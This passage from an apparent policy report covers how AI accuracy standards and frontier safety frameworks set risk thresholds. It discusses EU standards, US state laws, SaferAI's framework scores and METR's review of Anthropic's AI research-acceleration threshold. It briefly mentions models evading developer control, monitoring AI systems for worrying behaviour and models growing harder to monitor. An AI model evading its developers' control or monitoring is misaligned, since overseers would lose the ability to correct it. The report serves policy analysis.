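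The published descriptions suggest that the accuracy standard will set procedures rather than numerical limits. The original plan, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, was for "high-level horizontal requirements" (ones that apply to every sector) and a method for adapting them to particular uses. The newer description, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and also applies across sectors. Neither mentions such limits. A limit that suited both exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery would be hard to find, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also expected the standard to let providers choose the level of accuracy.

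"Requirements" can still be strict. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a sentence with "shall" in it can bind a provider to a procedure without fixing a result. Two invented clauses for the melanoma programs B and C, which find 95% and 70% of cancers, show the difference:

- "The provider shall choose metrics that reflect the harms in its risk analysis, test the system on people who resemble its future users and report the uncertainty of each result." Both programs can meet this.
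- "The system shall find at least 90% of melanomas." Only B can meet this.

The first clause would still rule out reporting plain accuracy for a rare disease and reveal when a system had been tested on only 20 patients. Other documents in preparation would add detail on measurement. One of them, prEN 18281, covers how to evaluate computer vision systems, such as those that read medical images.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. The draft standard for AI risk management, prEN 18228, could well take the same approach. A provider would then have to write down its limit before it could claim to have met it. Doctors, hospitals and specialised regulators can challenge a device maker's choice of criteria, but few comparable institutions examine hiring software.

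### Who should choose the level

A standards body could still set the numbers, as engineers did for lift ropes. Critics object that how many missed cancers or wrongly rejected applicants to accept is a political question, and that JTC 21 is not accountable to voters. The objection has gained legal weight because the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) that harmonised standards, and therefore any numbers in them, form part of EU law.

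Participation is formally open but takes years of skilled, mostly unpaid work. A large company can pay an engineer to attend the meetings, while a patients' association usually cannot. The European Commission says its StandICT.eu programme, which covers all of information technology, has given over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts. That averages about €8,000 each, which would not pay for much drafting. Some public-interest groups do take part. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

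Outsiders also have trouble finding out who drafts the standards. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21 and the minutes of one of its working groups. It also sent a lawyer's paper arguing that the drafting of standards must respect the rule of law, including transparency and the right to participate. The group then took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November she asked the Commission to act on the issue.

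Supporters of numerical limits reply that a standard without them leaves everyone unsure which test results are acceptable. The Omnibus warns of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across the EU if providers lack standards and guidance, and a purely procedural standard would solve only part of that problem. After reading the same test report, a French authority might accept program C and a Spanish one might reject it. The provider would have followed the standard and still not know whether it could sell the product throughout the EU.

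A procedural standard could also give a provider legal protection for a level of accuracy that only the provider has judged acceptable. Suppose the provider of C follows every step and the annex states that the standard covers the whole accuracy requirement. The provider then gains a presumption that finding 70% of melanomas is "appropriate", although neither JTC 21 nor the Commission ever considered that figure. An authority that finds it too low has to prove its case.

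The Commission could prevent this by citing only parts of the standard. It could grant the presumption of conformity for how a provider selects and measures its metrics, but withhold it for the level. Providers would get less than they had expected and would object, but the presumption should not cover the level when the standard does not specify what level is adequate.

The critics have the better argument about who should choose the level, at least where one group benefits from the system and another bears its errors. But their argument doesn't rule out setting one. The Act lets the Commission adopt *common specifications* if the requested standards are late or inadequate, and complying with these also gives a presumption of conformity. For a few uses with severe harms, the Commission could use them to set limits openly, with national governments voting on the text. It would need expert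 help and couldn't manage a figure for every use, but the people who chose the figures would be easier to identify and hold to account.

### General procedures and sector limits

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the tests, documents and duties that apply to every AI system, and that *sector profiles* add the metrics and limits for each kind of use. The general standard would leave marked places for these limits, so that a hospital program and a railway system could use the same family of robustness tests with different pass marks. Laboratories could reuse their tools and experience across sectors, and a general standard would not have to include a figure that was unsuitable for some of the sectors it covered.

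Machinery standards already have layers of this kind. One standard sets general principles for all machines, others deal with devices such as guards, and the most specific each cover a single type of machine, such as a press.

As an invented example, the second layer could add a profile requiring skin-cancer programs to find at least 90% of melanomas and clear at least 85% of healthy people, in a test where one person in 500 has the disease. The profile might also require a lower limit of at least 90% on the 95% confidence interval for the share of melanomas found, meaning the range of values compatible with the test result. Program B would pass if it found 190 of 200 cancers but not if it found 19 of 20, because the interval for such a small test reaches well below 90%. Program C would fail either way.

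The proposal answers the complaint that general standards cannot contain sensible numbers, but it does less to settle who should choose the numbers. If the same companies send the same experts to write the skin-cancer profile, critics can make the same objection to a smaller committee and a more technical text. Doctors and patients' groups have a clearer reason to join a discussion about melanoma than one about "AI trustworthiness", so a profile committee might be more balanced, but the Commission would still have to insist on that balance.

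Recent changes in the law support the proposal for products. The new articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the Commission to request standards that help providers comply with both the AI Act and the safety law for their product together. The Omnibus also moves most of the AI requirements for machinery into the machinery regulation, where the Commission must write equivalent ones that apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific standards exist, machinery manufacturers may rely on those for the AI Act.

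Hiring, exams, credit scoring and police work gain much less. The new duty to request joint standards refers only to the list of product safety laws, which does not include these uses. They also have no equivalent of the engineers and inspectors who have worked with lifts or medical devices for decades. The sector profiles would therefore probably come first where expertise and institutions already exist, and last where people disagree most about acceptable errors.

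Timing is another problem. According to the Omnibus, the joint standards should build on general AI standards that the Official Journal has already cited, but so far it has cited only the one on quality management. A profile that starts after the accuracy standard is finished will miss the December 2027 deadline. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that two layers need two kinds of supervisor, so a health authority and an AI authority may each assume that the other has checked the training data.

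### What a provider can do in the meantime

A provider of hiring software that intends to sell in December 2027 cannot wait for the accuracy standard. It can already adopt EN 18286 to gain the presumption of conformity for quality management, and it can buy the drafts that are in enquiry. DIN sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20. The drafts give no legal protection and may change, so a provider should use them to find gaps in its own tests but should not build a product around their exact wording.

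The provider has to justify its own choices on accuracy and acceptable risk. It could write a small sector profile that gives a metric for each serious harm, a limit, the reason for the limit and the test conditions. The reason matters most because an authority will question it. An official can examine a reason such as "Recruiters in our trial overlooked 14% of suitable applicants, so we set the limit at 10%", but not an appeal to "industry practice". If a later standard prescribes a different metric, the provider can calculate it from stored test results if it kept the individual answers as well as the totals.

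Where the limit is uncertain, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release. The hiring tool might first rank applicants for one employer while recruiters still read every application. The provider could compare the tool's rankings with the recruiters' decisions and extend the tool to more employers if it overlooked few people the recruiters would have chosen. This takes longer than a launch across the EU, but it produces evidence about the limit from real use.

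The Omnibus allows smaller companies to submit simplified technical documentation on a form that the Commission has yet to provide. It also extends simplified quality management from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. Neither change specifies what level of accuracy is sufficient.

The Omnibus also gives companies a reason to launch early. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties start may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company with a weak product could therefore hurry it onto the market in November 2027. The exemption would not last long for software that needs frequent major updates, but it rewards providers for not improving an old design.

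### Checks that a computer can run

Researchers have tried to automate part of this work by turning the Act into tests that a program can run. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the Act's broad requirements into technical ones for language models, links these to existing benchmarks and scores 12 models. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a company can compare two models or notice a weakness in fairness. However, the Act does not contain such a scale or set a passing score.

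The same gap appears in any automated check on a high-risk system. The hiring-software provider could write a program to test each new version against several of the Act's duties. The checks and figures here are invented.

| Duty in the Act | Automated check | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The system can record events automatically | Process 100 test applications and look for 100 log entries | Close to the Act's own wording |
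| The instructions declare the level of accuracy | Compare the declared level with the latest test result | The provider's declaration |
| The data are "sufficiently representative" | Each age group's share is within 5 percentage points of its share of real applicants | Whoever wrote the check |
| Accuracy is "appropriate" | The tool overlooks at most 10% of suitable applicants | Whoever wrote the check |
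| The system is robust against errors | Typing mistakes in a CV change its score by at most 3% | Whoever wrote the check |

The first two checks are reliable because they compare records with a stated duty or figure. They could catch a common failure, in which a company updates its model but forgets to change the accuracy stated in the instructions. A computer can repeat the checks every night at almost no cost.

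Each of the other three depends on a figure that is absent from the Act, though they look just as objective on the screen. If 12% of applicants are over 55 but only 6% of the people in the test data are, the tool fails the check on representative data with a margin of 5 percentage points and passes with a margin of 7. A margin in percentage points also works poorly for small groups, since a group that makes up 4% of applicants could be missing from the test data without causing a failure. A programmer may have chosen the margin quickly, perhaps without asking a lawyer.

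Borrowed figures cause a similar problem. A developer checking for discrimination might use the American four-fifths rule, which is familiar and easy to program, and fail any tool with an impact ratio below 0.8. The AI Act does not adopt that threshold. A European court could find discrimination at a ratio of 0.85 or accept an employer's justification for a ratio of 0.75.

Software that combines all five checks into a single "compliant" result would repeat the mistake of the New York auditors who supplied their own pass marks. It should report separately which duties the system meets, which it fails and which depend on a limit that someone chose. For each chosen limit, the provider should record who approved it and why, and rerun the check with a stricter and a looser limit. If the tool passes whether the limit on overlooked applicants is 8%, 10% or 12%, the exact choice matters little. If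 it passes only at 12%, someone with the authority to delay the release should review the case before the software marks it as compliant.

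## Leaving the numbers to the developers: frontier safety frameworks

Rather than wait for a standards body, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable AI models to write their own criteria, publish them and follow them. The EU lets developers show compliance in a similar way. The criteria go in a *frontier safety framework*, which describes how the developer will look for severe risks, at what point it will add safeguards and who may approve a release. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers then built on them.

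A provider of hiring software also picks its own level of accuracy under the AI Act, but an authority can object that the level is not "appropriate". California's law sets no such standard, so the state can punish a developer for failing to publish a framework or for breaking it, but not for setting its thresholds too high.

### What each text requires

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, has applied since January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

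- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These figures specify how bad the harm must be but not how likely. A risk threshold needs both. Without a set probability, one developer could put the yearly chance of such an incident at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, and each could decide for itself whether that was "material". The limit also applies to each incident separately, so a model that stole $2 million on its own in each of 1,000 unconnected incidents would take $2 billion without ever reaching the limit. A billion-dollar cyberattack in which a criminal closely directed the model also seems to fall outside the definition, because the model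 would be acting under human oversight.

A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it applies safeguards when a model reaches them. The law lets the developer choose one threshold or several tiers and sets no figure for any of them. Before or at each release, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

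A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. For a company just above the revenue limit, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The duty to follow one's own framework gives a cautious developer a reason to keep numbers out of it. If a developer promises to stop when a model succeeds in more than five of 50 simulated attacks, the Attorney General can check whether it stopped at six, but there is almost nothing to check if it only promises to "consider" stopping "as appropriate". SB 53 offers some protection against developers removing numbers later, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but a company can still write a vague framework from the start.

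New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act will also require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this when the law firm Morrison Foerster described the law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can only test specific commitments, so the audits will be much more useful if the frameworks become more exact before 2028.

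The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Signing it is one way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, and signatories must send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, is more demanding than SB 53. For each systemic risk, the developer normally defines tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has already reached. The developer must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. The developer still chooses the tiers, but the AI Office can ask for its reasoning.

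### One risk in three frameworks

The three best-known developers all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that better models could arrive so fast that dangerous abilities appear before anyone has built safeguards. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

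| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Pace at which its models' capabilities improve | Help that a model gives researchers; at the higher level, time needed for a new generation of model | Pace of AI progress |
| Level that triggers action | Two years' progress in one, with AI a substantial cause | "High": like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress "substantially" faster than in the past |
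| Alternative test | A model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost | A research agent better than any human scientist | A model that could do all the work of any AI research team at Google at competitive cost |
| Figure for the pace | 2 times | 5 times, at the higher level only | None |

Suppose all three companies were producing better models 2.5 times as fast as before, mainly because of AI. Anthropic would be over its threshold. OpenAI would probably be over its lower threshold but well short of its higher one, at which it is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 2.5 times was "substantially" faster. Knowing only that a company was "below its threshold" would therefore tell a regulator very little about how fast the company was progressing.

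The two figures also have no stated link to harm. A doubling is easy to remember and may well be a sensible point at which to take more care, but it doesn't show how much more likely a catastrophe is at 2 times than at 1.5.

### What a score of 18% means

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, examined the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored every framework on each criterion and published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

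Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
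| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 28% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **51%** |

The developers could improve their governance quickly by copying one another, but they could not improve their limits this way, because the best passages from all 12 documents combined would score only 28%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, numerical or otherwise, much as the AI Act does.

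Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was on paper, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company manages 18% of its risks. A developer might do well with a long document that everybody ignored, and would score badly with a short one even if its staff were careful. The scoring also took judgement, so small gaps between companies mean little. The ideal used to measure the companies comes from an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, Siméon Campos, and others, and it borrows practices that nuclear regulators and airlines have had decades to develop. Anthropic and perhaps others have since revised their frameworks, so the ranking may already be out of date.

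The specific gaps are harder to dismiss because anyone can check them in the documents. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and often left unclear who could veto a release. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so a company's standard could fall when its competitors' standards did. Some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies than to outsiders who want to hold those companies to account.

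### The developers' case against fixed numbers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that lawmakers should start with transparency, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do, and use what they learn to write stricter laws later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* quotes his fear that "overly prescriptive legislation" could turn into "safety theater", with companies working to pass tests that have little to do with the danger. The coaching for China's chatbot exam suggests the fear is reasonable.

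Developers also have a competitive reason to avoid fixed limits. If one company stops at a limit while its rivals carry on, it loses business and the world may be hardly any safer. Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Competition is a good reason to expect little from voluntary limits, but it is a weaker argument against legal limits, which would bind the rivals too.

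The best argument for a reasoned case is that some of these risks can't be measured with a single metric. To judge whether AI is speeding up research, an expert would want to see benchmark results, spending on computing power, staff numbers and interviews with researchers. A reasoned case can cover all of this evidence, including where it conflicts, whereas a pass mark has to be set on one measure.

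Transformer objects that Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves little time to gather evidence before legislating. Another weakness of reasoned cases is that they protect the public only if somebody outside the company can see the evidence and reject the argument. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, some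 of which METR had seen through other work with the company. Members of the public had no way to reach the same verdict, and METR had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

A numerical threshold does not remove the need for such a reader. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research contains a factor of 2, but in the autumn of 2026 specialists with access to the company's records still could not agree whether it had been crossed.

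### How Anthropic worded the threshold

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the wording. Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it will "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two. Three conditions apply to the doubling:

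1. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
2. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. It must seem likely that the acceleration will grow if the trend continues.

This is more precise than most frameworks because it specifies the metric, the level and the comparison. The choice of metric matters because its metric is how fast the models improve, not how productive the researchers are. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average answer from Anthropic's staff in informal Slack polls was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

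The two figures may nevertheless be compatible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers would have to work for the models to improve twice as fast. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training, so doubling the pace through algorithms alone would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If this matters as much as their labour, they would have to work faster by roughly the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times. A threshold of "researchers work twice as fast" would have been reached much earlier than the one Anthropic chose.

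### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

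METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The public wording was therefore defensible, but it made the result look misleadingly clear. No measurement of research speed is exact enough to separate 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public report could not have guessed how close the company thought it was. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. A company whose outside critics mostly share its conclusion would probably qualify easily for that exemption.

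Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and discussed the threshold in its filings to investors. The filings and the other documents from that autumn show how quickly Anthropic's position changed.

| Date (2026) | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Share prospectus | The company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
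| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress is about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two entries are consistent with each other. The system card covers one model, while Anthropic wrote in the amendment that it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones.

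### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at this question that any outsider has published. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on the assessment full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The main metric was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

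| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, the threshold would be 20 points a year, METR's main result would be 19, and its confidence interval would run from 15 to 28. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR found that most other ways of analysing the data fitted about equally well, so the choice of method matters at least as much as that uncertainty. If a law imposed a penalty at exactly double the earlier rate, lawyers on each side could find a respectable method that supported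 their client.

METR also did not make quite the comparison that the policy requires. It compared the recent pace with that from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy's threshold is twice the *fastest* pace Anthropic sustained over an extended period without significant help from AI. If that pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, then twice the baseline is only 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times the fastest pace. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's findings and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

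The second condition is easier to satisfy. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though it was very unsure of this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this amounts to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. On the same evidence, a policy that required AI alone to double the pace would not yet have applied, but Anthropic's requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling, so 80% is enough.

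### Meeting a threshold by forecast

The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the evidence is complete. Benchmarks measure existing models, so by the time the scores show a faster trend, the work behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had missed one acceleration in this way. For a danger that may grow quickly, a threshold that a forecast can trigger is better than one that requires measured results.

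But a forecast is much harder to check. Anthropic has not stated which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts of this kind but could not pass them on because Anthropic had redacted them. The public also has to work out the company's motives. Meeting the threshold brings extra work, which makes the admission more believable, but investors may be glad to read in a prospectus that a company's research is speeding up.

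The threshold works as an alarm rather than an upper limit on acceptable risk, and crossing it did not stop anything. Under the policy's plans for this situation, Anthropic would record critical development work and use AI to watch the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, which it calls having "eyes on everything". It would also carry out ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments, and publish its findings subject to outside review. In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

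It is also unclear how far Anthropic's policy is legally enforceable. The company describes it as voluntary, and in December 2025 it published a separate framework for complying with SB 53. Breaching the voluntary policy would not automatically breach that framework.

### What an outside auditor could have checked

An auditor who had arrived in October 2026 with full access could have settled some parts of Anthropic's claim and not others.

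| Question | Evidence | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Are the models improving twice as fast? | Benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and the date when staff first had each one | Recalculate the trend and report how much it changes with the method |
| Twice as fast as what? | Scores from earlier periods | Check that Anthropic chose the fastest period, as its policy requires |
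| Did AI cause it? | Computing power, staff numbers, interviews | Rule out some other causes; the rest is judgement |
| Will the pace double soon? | The company's forecasts | Confirm that they exist, date them and compare them with later results |
| Did the company do what it planned? | Records of monitoring, security work and assessments | Check most of it directly |

METR did much of the first three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. An outsider who looked only at released models would have underestimated the pace. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

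The terms of access were less satisfactory than the access itself. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and kept control of its method and conclusions. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is valid, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk the threshold addresses. Even so, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

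Other reviews had even tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had only the company's internal report as evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and METR expects different terms in future. But a financial regulator would not consider an auditor independent if its client could suppress the result. Access also sometimes comes too late. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, which left the public to take OpenAI's word that they worked.

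A government could largely solve the secrecy problem by having developers show a regulator the redacted evidence in confidence. Under California's SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years, but it does not routinely have to hand that version over. Illinois's auditors could fill this gap from 2028 if they are allowed to see the raw scores and forecasts and to report to the state as well as the company. They would also need enough staff, since METR's work on this one threshold took about 27 working weeks.

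The speed of a review also matters. METR published its review of the August report 16 weeks after the date the report covered. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old rate, they changed as much in those 16 weeks as they previously would have in 32. An annual audit could confirm that a company had kept its commitments but would usually be too late to affect a release. For a threshold like this one, an auditor would have to check the main figures every few months and do the full audit once a year.

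### How regulators have used the frameworks

In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

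These are sensible questions for a regulator that has just started. A framework gives the Commission a written account of what the company planned, and the incidents show where the plan fell short. If a company judged a risk acceptable and the harm then occurred, the Commission can ask whether the company has changed its threshold or only added a safeguard. But the questions a Commission spokesperson described are about incidents and practices, not whether the companies set their thresholds at the right level.

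The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they and their co-signatories complain that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

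Developers send California incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but the law exempts both from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregated report on the incidents each year. These reports may show how often incidents occur across the industry, but readers won't be able to match an incident to the framework that was supposed to prevent it. The Attorney General can make that match, and a first case against a developer for breaking its own framework would do more than any report to establish how specific a commitment must be for a court to enforce it.

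## Revising the criteria as practice changes

A figure that suits the technology when a legislature adopts it may fit it poorly two years later. The *compute threshold*, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, is a good example because it is exact and its history is short and public. The EU chose 10²⁵ operations in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) still lists that figure as in force.

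### What the threshold counts

To train a language model, a developer repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes text. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common approximation for the total is

*operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's figure. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would be just over it.

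The metric has practical advantages for a legislator. A developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of text before training starts, so it knows months in advance whether the law will apply, whereas a test of abilities requires a finished model. Counting operations also costs almost nothing, and outsiders can check the count, an advantage some experts mentioned in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the threshold of 10²⁵ after about 29 days. If the developer's bill showed three months' rental, that would be hard to reconcile with a claim to have stayed below the threshold. But the EU still relies heavily on what developers declare.

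A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model at the Act's threshold was estimated to cost tens of millions of euros.

California's SB 53 set a figure ten times higher, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The table draws on their account and Ansari's, the list of EU duties in The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), and the date of the US revocation given by Prabhakar and colleagues.

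| Place | Figure | Status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10²⁵ | In force | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
| California | 10²⁶ | In force | The duties in SB 53, the heaviest only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| US federal government | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government |
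| UK | Comparable, but less prescriptive | Not in statute | No binding duty |

Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions (counting the EU as one) that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

### How a model can stay below the line

Suppose a developer trained model A with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's duties apply to it. As researchers find better training methods, newer models need fewer operations to perform equally well. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

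| Time since A | Operations needed to match A, at 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| One year | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| Two years | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²¹ |

Even at the slowest rate, a competitor could match A with a model below the line after one year. If A cost €60 million to train, an equally good model would cost about €7 million after two years at the slowest rate and €17,000 at the fastest, even if computing itself became no cheaper. That range is also so wide that a lawmaker who wanted to correct the figure for two years of efficiency gains wouldn't know whether to divide it by 9 or by 3,600.

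A developer can also improve results by using more computation after training. Suppose model B took only 10²⁴ operations to train and solves 15% of a set of hard programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 80% for A. If B makes ten independent attempts at each problem and a program picks out any correct solution, B solves

*1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%*

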